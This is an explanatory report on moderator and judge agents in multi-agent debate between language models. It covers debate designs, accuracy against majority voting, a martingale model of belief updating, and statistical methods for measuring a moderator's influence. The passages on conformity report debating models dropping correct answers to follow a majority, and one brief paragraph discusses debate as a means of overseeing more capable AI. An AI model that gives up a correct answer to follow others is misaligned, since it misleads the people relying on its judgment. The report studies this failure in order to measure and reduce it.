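# When a Moderator Agent Steers a Debate Between Language Models, Whose Judgment Decides

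## What a moderator agent does in a debate between language models

In multi-agent debate, two or more language models answer the same question, read each other's arguments and revise their answers over several rounds. Researchers use it mainly to get more accurate answers from existing models without further training. In many versions, the models debate on their own and a vote decides the final answer. In others, an additional agent, the moderator, runs the discussion and may also decide the final answer.

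Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the procedure its usual form in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. In one of their examples, three copies of the same model received a question about a cube with a positive integer on each face. Each corner carries the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there, and the eight corner numbers add up to 1001. The models had to choose whether the six face numbers add up to 18, 13, 1001 or 31.

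In the first round each copy answered alone, and the answers were 18, 1001 and 31. Each copy then received the other two responses, reasoning included, with a request to update its own. In the second round all three answered 31, which is correct. (The corner numbers add up to the product of three sums, one for each pair of opposite faces. Since 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13 and every pair adds up to at least 2, the pairs must add up to 7, 11 and 13, which makes 31.)

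The three copies are debaters, models that propose and defend an answer. If they still disagree after the last round, a majority vote usually decides the final answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) uses the same sequence of independent answers, rounds of revision and a vote. On the cube question, a vote right after the first round would have settled nothing, because the three debaters gave three different answers.

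A debate's accuracy means little without a single-model baseline, the accuracy of one model answering alone. Du and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a model from early 2023, on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. One copy alone got 77% right, a majority vote among copies that answered independently got 81%, and debate got 85%. With 100 problems the standard error is about four points, so the difference between voting and debate could be chance. That difference was larger on arithmetic expressions, where one copy alone got 67%, a vote got 69%, and debate got 82%.

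The baseline also depends on how the single model is prompted. *Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, on 500 problems from GSM8K, the same grade-school benchmark. The model got 22.2% right when it answered directly and 83.4% when it was instructed to reason step by step. Two copies in debate, with a majority vote at the end, got 79.0%, which is better than one model answering directly but worse than one model reasoning step by step.

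### The moderator's powers

A moderator is an agent that manages the debate, and what that amounts to depends on the powers its designers give it.

- Choosing who speaks in a round, and in what order. Some moderators can also cut a speaker off in mid-message or change the list of participants.
- Asking questions, for instance about a step that a debater skipped.
- Voicing a view of its own while the debate is still going.
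- Summarising the discussion so far. This is a larger power than it sounds wherever the debaters work from the summary instead of each other's messages.
- Stopping the debate, or ordering another round.
- Deciding the final answer. An agent with this power is a judge. A moderator may or may not also be the judge.

Hu and colleagues write the outcome of a debate as $\hat{y} = \mathcal{F}(\mathcal{H}_t)$, where $t$ is the round at which the debate stops, $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the transcript up to that round, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the rule that turns the transcript into an answer, either a vote or a judge. A moderator with the power to judge replaces the vote in $\mathcal{F}$, and one with the power to stop the debate sets $t$. The other powers (speaking order, questions, opinions, summaries) change what the debaters write. A moderator that doesn't decide the final answer can therefore still influence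 it, because it may have helped create the majority that wins the vote.

One agent often holds several powers at once. This dates back at least to *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), where a judge manages the whole process. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) is a recent example that prints its moderator's instructions in full. Two debaters argue over a question from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. One must defend the correct answer and the other a wrong one, which a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, supplied as the most confusing alternative.

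After each round, the moderator evaluates both sides and may ask the debaters for more detail. If it has a clear preference, it summarises its reasons and gives the answer that, in the wording of its instructions, "you think is correct", and the debate ends. Otherwise another round follows. The moderator is advised to wait for at least two exchanges before committing to an answer. In some experiments it could also interrupt a debater. The same model therefore questions the debaters, gives its own view, ends the debate and decides the answer. It controls everything except the order of speaking, which is pro first, then con.

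The words "you think" refer to the moderator's own belief about the question, which may differ from its verdict on who argued better. The moderator's own ability therefore matters a good deal. On 100 questions, without interruptions, a Llama-3.1-8B moderator chose the correct side 52% of the time, about the same as random guessing between two answers. The 70B version chose correctly 65% of the time. The debaters came from the same three models in both cases, so the 13-point gap came from changing the moderator.

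Other designs give the moderator much less to do. In Hu and colleagues' work, the moderator's prompt is a few lines long and lets it only order the debate to continue, or stop it and give an answer. The moderator cannot question the debaters or explain its decision. Hu and colleagues deliberately left out richer interventions to isolate whether another round is worth having. Their moderator is still freer in one way than the one in *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication*, which must pick one of the debaters' two answers, because their prompt does not rule out an answer that no debater proposed.

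*Beyond Frameworks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests the opposite extreme with GPT-4o. An "instructor agent" chooses who speaks in each round and in what order. It also writes the summary that all participants work from, judges when the discussion has gone far enough, and selects the final decision. The comparison groups organise themselves and decide by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. Wang and colleagues note the risk that the instructor becomes a single point of failure.

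### How common these roles are

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 papers containing 151 distinct debate designs. A judge appears in 38.4% of the designs, a summarizer in 21.9%, and a leader or moderator in 17.2%. Rarer roles are the verifier, which checks facts or intermediate results (6.0%), and the editor, which writes the final text (3.3%).

Motger and colleagues use "leader" and "moderator" only for an agent that coordinates turns, speakers and structure, whereas this report also calls an agent a moderator if it summarises or decides. Their percentages overlap, because one agent may be leader, summarizer and judge together. The share of designs with at least one of those three roles is therefore between 38.4% and 77.5%, and cannot be narrowed further from the published percentages.

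In the survey by Motger and colleagues, the debaters collectively decide the final answer in 52.3% of designs, and a judge decides in 39.1%. Another 4.0% are hybrids, which usually use a judge only when the debaters fail to agree. Among the 97 designs with an explicit method for settling the answer, 46.4% use a majority vote. The survey excludes newer designs because paper collection ended in July 2025.

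They also found that in 81.5% of designs, all the agents in a debate run on the same underlying model, though some of these designs also tested mixtures of models. A moderator built this way has no knowledge that the debaters lack. Any advantage it has comes from having different instructions, having no answer of its own to defend, and being able to compare all the arguments side by side.

### Whose judgment wins

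When a moderator joins a debate and the question and debaters stay the same, the final answer may follow the debaters' majority, a minority with a better argument, or the opinion the moderator would have formed from the question alone. The issue is how often each happens, and whether the answer is closer to the truth than the one the group would have reached without a moderator.

The final answer often doesn't show whose judgment decided it. Suppose a moderator had stopped the cube debate after the first round, when the three debaters had answered 18, 1001 and 31, and had chosen 31. It may have relied on the reasoning of the one debater who had found 31, or it may have worked out 31 by itself, in which case the debate made no difference. After the second round it is even harder to tell, because all three debaters agree and a moderator that answers correctly could be following any of them.

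Disagreements are more informative, and they are common. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) found that groups of three debaters split two to one in 39.1% of cases across six benchmarks. The lone debater was right in 25.5% of those splits, so a perfect judge could add about ten percentage points to the accuracy of a majority vote. But a judge that sided with the minority at random would usually lower accuracy, because the majority in a split is still more likely to be right. The language-model judge in that comparison lowered accuracy by 1.37 points.

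*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) separates cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right from cases where the majority was right. A majority vote always fails in the first kind. A language-model judge chose the right answer in 6.7% of those cases on GSM8K and in 72.7% on AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems. When the majority was right, the same judge kept the right answer in 89.6% of cases on GSM8K and 83.3% on AMC. On GSM8K, the easier benchmark, the judge therefore rejected right majorities at a higher rate than it accepted right minorities. These figures don't show whether the judge was weighing the arguments or relying on its own opinion when it departed from the vote.

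A moderator that shows its own opinion is not always at fault. If the moderator is the stronger model, its opinion may be the best evidence available, in which case a group that overrules it will do worse. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns language models as legal decision tools, similarly argues that a judge is "not simply a transmission mechanism for the arguments of the parties". A judge who never changes their mind is a bad judge, and so is one who always agrees with the latest or most skilful speaker. On this account, a judge should have their own view and be ready to give it up for a good reason.

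A debate may fail to shift a moderator's wrong opinion, and even when the opinion is correct, the debate may have made no difference. The debate's results should therefore be compared with those of the moderator answering alone. Hu and colleagues' results allow this comparison because their debaters and their prompted judge were all Llama-3.1-8B. On GSM8K, debate with the judge got 80.0% right and used about 28 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as one copy reasoning step by step, which got 83.4%. On AMC, the debate solved 21 of 83 problems, compared with 14 for the single copy. The sample is small, but it suggests that the exchange can help on problems the model usually fails alone.

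It is much harder to tell a well-informed moderator from a stubborn one when there is no answer key. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that a judge's prior beliefs play a significant role in subjective domains. One way to study this is to make the prior explicit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) includes prompts that give a model judge a belief on the topic and tell it to take that belief into account, but allow it to change its mind if the debate gives strong enough reasons.

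The stakes are highest in the oversight of advanced AI. Researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so the judge may have to rule on arguments it could not have produced. The judge gains nothing from the debaters' greater ability if it falls back on its prior opinion, but if it yields to whichever side is more persuasive, the debaters decide the outcome.

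## What goes wrong when debaters are left to themselves

When a debate ends in a vote, it may outperform a single model because it collects several answers or because the debaters can revise them. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated these effects by comparing a majority vote among five copies of a model before any exchange with the vote after two, three or five rounds of debate. They used seven benchmarks, ranging from arithmetic to medical questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, a single copy averaged 72.1%, the best debate format 73.8%, and the vote without debate 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

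For these models, voting produced the whole gain, and exchanging arguments lost part of it. The averages slightly understate how well debate did, though, because Qwen's loss came from the two mathematical benchmarks. On the other five, Qwen averaged 70.3% with two rounds of debate and 69.1% with the vote. Llama still did better with the vote on those five, by 66.1% to 64.7%. The larger Qwen2.5-32B scored almost the same on GSM8K with a vote (94.3%) as with debate (94.0%).

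Small choices in scoring can reverse the comparison between debate and voting. When Choi and colleagues extracted the GSM8K answers with Du and colleagues' rules, debate beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told the debaters to write the final answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the advantage that Du and colleagues measured for debate may therefore come from correct answers that the scoring program missed. In the GPT-3.5 era, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues had already found that debate did not reliably beat voting over independent answers and depended heavily on its settings (*Should we be going MAD?*, 2024).

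### Why an exchange may add nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a simple mathematical model of a debater. The debater holds a positive weight $\alpha^{(k)}$ for each possible answer $k$ and gives that answer with probability $\alpha^{(k)}/\sum_j \alpha^{(j)}$. Its belief in the right answer, $p$, is its probability of giving that answer. After each round, it counts how many times each answer was given among itself and the debaters it can read, and adds each count to that answer's weight.

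Let $S$ be the sum of a debater's weights and $n$ the number of answers it reads. If the debaters it reads have the same belief $p$ on average, they give $np$ right answers on average, and the expected new belief is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{pS + np}{S + n} = p.$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game.

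In a simple example, three debaters answer a question with two possible answers. Each debater starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each is right with probability 60%. Each then reads all three answers and adds 1 to the matching weight for every answer, which brings its total weight to 8.

| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Each debater's new belief in the right answer |
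|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

Weighted by their probabilities, the four new beliefs average exactly 60%. The belief changes in every debate, sometimes by a lot, but the rises and falls cancel out. A majority vote on the first answers is right 64.8% of the time, which is better than any one debater. A vote after the exchange is right slightly less often, 64.2% of the time, because all three debaters have now been influenced by the same answers. If those answers were misleading, the debaters are likely to be wrong together.

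Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one to begin with, and Choi and colleagues assume that it is. If each of the three debaters were right 40% of the time, their vote would be right only 35.2% of the time. On such questions, neither voting nor debate can be expected to correct the group's answer.

### What a moderator would have to bring

In the same example, a moderator improves on this only if it is right more often than the debaters. Suppose the moderator adds its own answer and the debaters count it as a fourth. If the moderator is right with probability $q$, the expected new belief is $(3 + 1.8 + q)/9$. That is 60% for a moderator as good as the debaters, 63.3% for one that is right 90% of the time, and 57.8% for one that is right 40% of the time.

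A moderator could also decide which answers the debaters get to read. Removing one at random leaves the expected belief at 60%. Removing half of the wrong answers and none of the right ones raises it to about 65%, and this moderator needn't be able to solve the question itself, as long as it can recognise some of the errors. Within the model, then, a moderator raises the debaters' average belief only if it brings information they lack or is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. More rounds or a more orderly discussion would make no difference. (There is one small exception for the vote: calling it before the exchange keeps the 64.8%, and this takes no knowledge at all.)

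Choi and colleagues tested several interventions of this kind with Qwen2.5-7B. In one, a debater that had once given the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This requires the answer key, so it measures how well debaters could do if they could perfectly tell right answers from wrong ones. Average accuracy after five rounds was 82.9%, compared with about 71% for ordinary debate. In another, debaters adopted the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time, and accuracy reached 75.8%. This recovered most of the accuracy lost in ordinary debate but still fell short of the 76.9% from voting without debate, as one would expect from a rule that uses only the information already in the vote.

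They also tested a format in which a central agent reads all the responses and writes the updated response in each round. It averaged between 65.5% and 66.7% with Qwen and between 56.7% and 60.9% with Llama, worse in both cases than one copy answering alone. The central agent ran on the same model as the others and had no extra information, and its control over the shared text did not make up for that.

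### Where the assumptions fail

The argument assumes that the debaters start out identical, that they all read each other, and that they count answers without weighing reasons. The second assumption matters because an agent that reads only some of the others can have neighbours whose average belief differs from its own. Choi and colleagues give the example of three debaters in a line, where the two at the ends read only the middle one and themselves. If only one of the end debaters answers correctly in the first round, the beliefs drift apart, the condition for a martingale fails, and the drift may not be towards the truth.

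Their measurements also fit the theory less well than they suggest. Over five rounds, the average accuracy of the five Qwen debaters barely changed on HellaSwag, a benchmark about completing everyday descriptions (79.0% to 78.7%), but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. On arithmetic, it was 54.0% in the first recorded round of debate, compared with 81.4% for a copy answering alone. A martingale predicts neither drop, so debate may lower these models' accuracy on average rather than leave it unchanged.

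The assumption about reasons is the most important one. A debater that reads a proof can check it, and a checked proof is better evidence than the number of debaters who agree. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds such a check to the mathematical model, and belief in the right answer then rises on average whenever the check favours that answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gets the same average rise by letting debaters weight each other's answers by stated confidence, provided that confidence correlates with correctness. Whether real debaters meet these conditions is an empirical question.

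*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested debaters on logic puzzles in which each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. The debaters, usually three models of different strength such as gpt-5-nano and gemini-2.5-flash-lite, had to work out every character's role from the characters' statements. Each debater first solved the whole puzzle alone, then they debated one character at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion. A vote on each character decided the final answer, and a stronger model, such as GPT-5, broke ties.

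On puzzles with four characters, the group's vote was fully correct 17.3% of the time before the debate and 69.3% after it. With eight characters, the share rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. The average debater also improved, from 35.3% to 77.1% on the four-character puzzles, so neither voting nor the tie-breaker can explain the gain. Before the debate, the vote did worse than the average debater, which can happen when two weak models outvote a strong one, a case that a theory about identical debaters doesn't cover.

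It is less clear how much the arguments themselves helped. Wu and colleagues found that the strongest member's ability limits what a group achieves, so the debate may mostly have spread the best model's solution, which a user could have got by asking that model alone. The debaters also had many chances to reconsider, and none of the six controlled comparisons includes models that reconsider in private. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) does include such a comparison, for models in reasoning mode, and private revision ended with fewer correct answers than debate. The chance to reconsider is therefore unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

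### How a majority wins without being right

The martingale result concerns an average over many debates, and each single debate can still settle firmly on a wrong answer. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), offer an account of how this happens. In their theory, a model first infers an underlying idea from the question and the messages it reads, and then answers from that idea. The probability of an idea $\theta$ is proportional to

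$$P(x \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)\,\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta),$$

where $x$ is the question and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the debaters' messages. Every message multiplies the odds. If each of five messages is twice as probable under a wrong idea as under the right one, together they shift the odds by a factor of $2^5 = 32$, and the question itself would have to favour the right idea even more strongly to prevail.

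Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar messages grows, the idea they share comes to determine the next answer completely. With many copies of the same model, the most likely idea stops changing from round to round. They also prove that expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more models share a misconception, meaning that they rate the same wrong idea as a better explanation of the question than the right one. Adding debaters is unlikely to help, since models trained on much the same data tend to have the same misconceptions.

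The first two theorems are about limits with infinitely many messages or models, but real debates have three to six debaters. The mechanism is plausible for small groups too, because a debater who reads only five messages could still treat five copies of one error as five independent pieces of evidence. In an experiment, Estornell and Liu gave models eleven responses and varied how many supported one randomly chosen answer. GPT-3.5, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral all became more likely to repeat that answer as more responses supported it.

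They also tried to improve the debate between rounds by passing on only a varied and relevant subset of the messages, and by having a model list the errors in each message and rewrite it. A moderator could do both. With six copies of GPT-3.5, these changes raised accuracy on the high-school questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, from 74% to 79%. With six copies of Mistral, they raised it only from 65% to 66%, which matches a single copy, and some of the changes lowered accuracy when used alone.

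### Right answers lost and wrong answers corrected

A debater conforms when it adopts a view because others hold it, and not because of their reasons. Counting changed answers overstates conformity, because models often change their answers when simply asked to reconsider. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates the two effects in GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro questions. Of the answers the model kept when asked to reconsider, 29.3% changed to another debater's answer when it saw the others' answers without reasons. This is conformity in a strict sense, and a moderator might weaken it, for instance by hiding who gave which answer. But in 55.1% of all cases where the model changed its answer after seeing the others' answers without reasons, it also changed its answer when only asked to reconsider.

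*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tested debate in groups of three models drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Across ten groups and three benchmarks, the vote after two rounds of debate was less accurate than the vote before debate in 21 of 30 comparisons. All ten groups got worse on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. The largest loss was 12 points, for a group of one Llama and two Mistral copies on MMLU, and the largest gain was 5.6 points. Many of the individual differences could be due to chance, since each rests on five samples of 100 questions, but the overall direction is hard to attribute to chance.

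More debaters switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from wrong to right. A debater was most likely to give up a right answer when no other debater shared it. Promising the models a reward for correct answers did not help, and in many cases they abandoned more right answers. A moderator that only reminds the debaters to care about the truth would probably not help much either.

In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, debaters that began a step of the debate in a correct majority ended it correct more than 97% of the time. When they began in a wrong majority, gemini-2.5-flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases, gpt-5-mini in 30.0%, and the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite in only 3.6%. These corrections were rare but contributed more to the final accuracy than any other kind of change. Groups that started without a clear majority also did better in the end, other things being equal. A second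 pass through the puzzle, visible confidence scores and a different order of topics had no significant effect.

A correct minority can also give up its answer. In *SLMJury* (2026), copies of the small model Qwen3-4B debated whether an answer was correct. When they disagreed at the start, the copy that was right gave way 35–40% of the time. Debate lowered accuracy only slightly, from 87.8% for one copy to 87.0%, because the copies agreed from the start on most questions.

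Debate can also do more good than harm. In the test set of *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, it turned 251 correct majorities wrong and corrected 804 wrong ones. Results were less favourable in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), which compared a panel's verdicts with those of a single reference model on whether a text is supported by its sources. When the two disagreed, the panel was right in 54.3%, 50.2% and 29.6% of cases on three datasets. Whether debate helps or hurts evidently depends on the models and the task.

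The moderator therefore has a harder job than preventing conformity. Early disagreement can come before a correct majority is lost or before a wrong one is corrected, so a moderator that steps in whenever debaters disagree may block more corrections than errors. It has to tell the two cases apart while the debate is running.

### Disagreement that changes nothing

Most of these results come from 2023 to 2025 models. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested newer ones (GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling) and found almost the opposite tendency. Groups of two or three debated 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Debaters' last answers matched their first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the group. These questions have no correct answer, so keeping an opinion is not an error, and the result doesn't show that newer models would keep a correct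 answer in mathematics.

The instructions did change the tone. Debaters told to seek common ground reported strong agreement with the message they were answering in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% when they were told to stress-test each other's positions. An outside model that read the replies without seeing these self-reports largely confirmed them. A moderator could therefore make a debate look vigorous or harmonious with hardly any effect on the debaters' answers.

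Qian also gave one debater a private instruction to oppose the other's central conclusion. The recipient then changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% when the debate took its natural course. Qwen mostly kept its choice, but its average endorsement of its own earlier statement fell from 6.76 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale.

Qian attributes this stability to the debaters working from the same prompt and much the same knowledge, so they rarely have anything new to tell each other. In one of the few debates where a debater did switch, its partner had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the debater had overlooked. Qian did not test this explanation directly. Part of the stability may also have a simpler cause, because the debaters strongly agreed with most of the messages they received, even without instructions about tone. If Qian's explanation is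 right, a moderator would help more by supplying a missing fact than by demanding more disagreement.

### Consensus on matters of judgment

Debate can also go wrong in grading tasks. *CLIN* (2026), which had Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude rate the creativity of short Persian texts, found only negligible differences between debate and a majority vote. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) found that debate can do considerably worse than a single judge. Song, Kim and colleagues had six models, from GPT-4o-mini to Qwen3.5-27B, score 600 Korean essays and 700 English summaries from 1 to 5, and compared the results with human raters' scores.

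In the debate, one copy of a model played a strict judge and another a lenient one. They read each other's scores and reasons over four rounds of revision, and the final score was the average of their last scores. The debate was less accurate than a single judge, with a root-mean-square error of 0.94 points versus 0.64 on the essays and 0.81 versus 0.68 on the summaries. It also ranked the texts less accurately on both tasks.

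Most of the loss in accuracy came from the roles. When both copies had the same neutral instructions, the error fell to 0.73 on the essays and 0.69 on the summaries, close to the single judge. The strict role lowered the pair's scores. Human raters gave the essays 3.49 on average, a single judge gave 3.35, and the strict and lenient pair gave 2.90. The pair's agreed score was well below the midpoint between the scores the two roles gave separately, so their biases did not cancel out. Hiding each judge's numerical scores from the other made the errors larger.

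Using different models for the strict and lenient roles did not remove the problem. With Qwen3.5-9B as the strict judge and Gemma-3-27B as the lenient one, the error on the essays was 1.14 points, more than twice the 0.53 points when Gemma judged alone. With the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma, the result depended on which was strict. A moderator that assigns roles can therefore shift the group's verdict without giving an opinion.

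## How to measure whose judgment decided the outcome

A moderator whose own answer usually matches the final answer may have had no influence on it. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, that the moderator alone is right on 90% of them, and that the group without a moderator is also right on 90%. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% even though the moderator took no part in the debate. A moderator that runs on the same model as the debaters will tend to make the same mistakes, which raises agreement further.

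To find the moderator effect, an experimenter has to change something about the moderator and see whether the outcome changes. This is easier with language models than with people, because the same models can debate the same question again with no memory of the previous attempt.

### Assigning moderators at random

If moderators are assigned to groups at random, the groups are alike on average, and any systematic difference between moderators' outcomes comes from the moderators. A common summary is $R^2$, the share of the variation in outcomes that is due to differences between moderators. It is the variance of the moderators' average outcomes, weighted by the number of debates each one led, divided by the variance of the individual outcomes. It is 0 if every moderator has the same average outcome, and 1 if the moderator alone is enough to predict every outcome.

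In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (2007), Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu used this measure for the leaders of public meetings in São Tomé and Príncipe. Their formula relates $R^2$ to a moderator's power, which is easier to interpret than $R^2$.

A group chooses between option 1 and option 0. Without a moderator's intervention, it picks option 1 with probability $q$. A share $\alpha$ of the moderators favour option 1 and the rest favour option 0. If a group would otherwise pick the option its moderator doesn't favour, the moderator reverses the choice with probability $\beta$.

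Under a moderator who favours option 1, the group picks that option unaided with probability $q$, and the moderator converts a share $\beta$ of the remaining cases. The probability of option 1 is therefore $q + (1-q)\beta$, or $\beta + q(1-\beta)$. Under a moderator who favours option 0, option 1 wins only if the group picks it and the moderator fails to overturn it, which has probability $q(1-\beta)$. These two probabilities differ by exactly $\beta$. Averaged over all moderators, the probability of option 1 is

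$$m = \alpha\beta + q(1-\beta).$$

A quantity that takes one value with probability $\alpha$ and another, $\beta$ away from it, with probability $1-\alpha$ has variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)\beta^2$. This is the variation between moderators. The outcome itself is 1 with probability $m$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $m(1-m)$. Dividing gives

$$R^2 = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\beta^2}{m(1-m)}.$$

Suppose that groups left alone pick option 1 60% of the time, that half the moderators favour it, and that a moderator can overturn 40% of the outcomes it dislikes. Option 1 then wins 76% of the time under moderators who favour it and 36% of the time under those who don't. The moderators' preferences explain only 16% of the variation in outcomes, which makes their power seem much smaller than it is.

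In fact, $R^2$ can never exceed $\beta$. The average $m$ is a weighted mean of $\alpha$ and $q$, with weights $\beta$ and $1-\beta$. Since the curve $x(1-x)$ bends downwards, its height at a weighted mean is at least the weighted mean of its heights:

$$m(1-m) \;\ge\; \beta\,\alpha(1-\alpha) + (1-\beta)\,q(1-q) \;\ge\; \beta\,\alpha(1-\alpha).$$

Replacing the denominator of $R^2$ with the smaller quantity on the right gives $R^2 \le \beta$, so the explained share, once corrected for chance, is a lower bound on the moderators' power.

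The $R^2$ from São Tomé was roughly one third. If moderators favour option 1 as often as groups choose it when left alone, then $\alpha = q$, so $m = \alpha$ and the formula reduces to $R^2 = \beta^2$. An $R^2$ of one third then gives a $\beta$ of about 0.58, meaning that moderators overturn more than half of the outcomes they dislike. This estimate depends on the assumption about $\alpha$ and $q$. If groups left alone always chose option 1 and moderators were evenly split, the same $R^2$ would give a $\beta$ of 0.50. If groups were evenly split and only one moderator in ten favoured option 1, it would give about 0.76.

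If all the moderators hold the same opinion, $\alpha$ is 0 or 1 and the formula gives an $R^2$ of zero, however much influence they have. For example, ten copies of one language model could determine every answer and still explain none of the variation. A low $R^2$ is therefore evidence of weak moderators only if the moderators disagree with each other. The experimenter should also calculate $R^2$ separately for each question, because a moderator that favours option 1 on one question and option 0 on the next may look neutral when the two are pooled.

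The formula can also overstate the influence of a moderator's opinion. Moderators differ in skill as well as opinion, and one that asks better questions will get different outcomes. $R^2$ reflects both differences, but the formula attributes all of it to opinion.

### How much variation chance explains

Even if every moderator had the same effect, $R^2$ would be above zero because some moderators would happen to get debates that ended differently. With $k$ moderators and $n$ debates, $R^2$ would average about $(k-1)/(n-1)$ by chance alone. *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination* (Soch, 2025) proves this for normally distributed errors. The same average holds for yes-or-no outcomes if moderators are matched to debates purely at random.

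This can be large. If 20 moderators lead three debates each, chance explains 19/59 of the variation on average, or 32%, so an observed $R^2$ of one third is almost exactly what we would expect from moderators who made no difference. The result also varies a lot from one experiment to the next. The formula in Soch's *Variance of the coefficient of determination under the null hypothesis* (2025) gives a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points here.

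The usual correction replaces $R^2$ with $1-(1-R^2)(n-1)/(n-k)$. For those 60 debates, it reduces $R^2$ from one third to under 2%, and the implied $\beta$ (with $\alpha = q$) falls from 0.58 to 0.13. If the same 20 moderators led 50 debates each and the uncorrected $R^2$ were still one third, the corrected value would be 32% and $\beta$ would still be about 0.57. Running 1,000 debates is expensive with people but often affordable with language models.

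In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) estimate the role of chance by shuffling the leaders at random many times and calculating $R^2$ after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a higher $R^2$ than the real data. Because political leaders and chief executives serve for consecutive years, Berry and Fowler move each leader's whole term as a block, so that a long boom under one leader isn't mistaken for skill. Earlier studies had typically reported that chief executives have large effects on their firms, but this test found little evidence of any. For debates between models, shuffling the moderators among debates on the same question should usually be enough.

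### Assigning the moderator's opinion at random

Randomly assigning moderators can't separate a moderator's opinion from its other traits. An experimenter can separate them by choosing the opinion at random and instructing the moderator to support it. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, were the first to assign the direction of moderators' influence this way, in a classroom experiment.

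A randomly assigned opinion is unrelated to the truth, the group's existing beliefs and the moderator's ability. If groups favour option 1 more often when their moderator was told to support it, this can't be because the moderator and the group both saw the right answer. In the model above, the difference between groups pushed towards option 1 and groups pushed towards option 0 is $\beta$, so we can measure it without knowing $\alpha$ or $q$.

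Spada and Vreeland recorded each participant's preference confidentially before the discussion and by secret ballot after it. For comparison, they included neutral moderators, who read statements at the same points in the discussion as the other moderators but expressed no opinion. Without this comparison, a change of mind in the moderator's direction would count as influence even if it would have happened anyway. Experiments on language models need this control at least as much as experiments on people do, because GPT-4o often changed its answer in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* when it was merely asked to reconsider.

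It matters whether the moderator pushes with the majority or against it. Suppose that groups with a neutral moderator choose option 1 in 80% of debates, and that moderators can overturn 40% of the outcomes they dislike.

- Moderators who support option 1 raise its share to 88%, a gain of 8 points.
- Moderators who support option 0 lower its share to 48%, a loss of 32 points.

The moderators had the same power in both cases, achieving 40% of the possible change. The second effect looks four times as large only because there were 80 points to lose and 20 to gain. Spada and Vreeland faced this limit because large majorities already favoured one option, so their estimates are much more precise for moderators who argued against the majority.

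On questions with a known answer, randomizing which answer the moderator argues for can also test whether debaters respond to reasons. Some moderators will argue for the right answer and others for a wrong one. If both groups persuade the same share of the debaters who initially disagree with them, the debaters are probably deferring to the moderator. If moderators with the right answer persuade a much larger share, the debaters are at least partly judging the arguments.

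Spada and Vreeland's moderators gave an endorsement and an argument together, and the experiment was not designed to separate their effects. With language models, one set of moderators could give only an endorsement, a second only the argument, and a third both.

This method measures how much a moderator could steer the outcome if it tried. In ordinary use, a moderator supports its own answer, which should be right more often than one drawn at random, and it may argue better for that answer than for an assigned one. A moderator can therefore have a large $\beta$ and still usually help.

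### Sorting questions by who was right

To find out whether a moderator with its own opinion helps or harms, one can ask it for an answer before it sees any of the debate. The timing is important. In São Tomé, the leaders' preferences were recorded a week after the meetings, when the groups could already have influenced them. (Spada and Vreeland think this unlikely, since it would require leaders who were both very persuasive and very easily persuaded.)

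*When Order Matters* (2026) uses standalone answers of this kind to measure influence between a stronger and a weaker side in a debate. It counts only questions on which the two sides initially disagree, then reports how often the final answer matches each side's initial answer. Answers given during the debate would be a poor baseline because earlier messages may have influenced them.

The same approach works for a moderator and the debaters' initial majority. With an answer key, we can sort the questions into four groups by whether the moderator and the majority were each right at the start. The invented numbers below compare two moderators, A and B, that would score the same answering alone.

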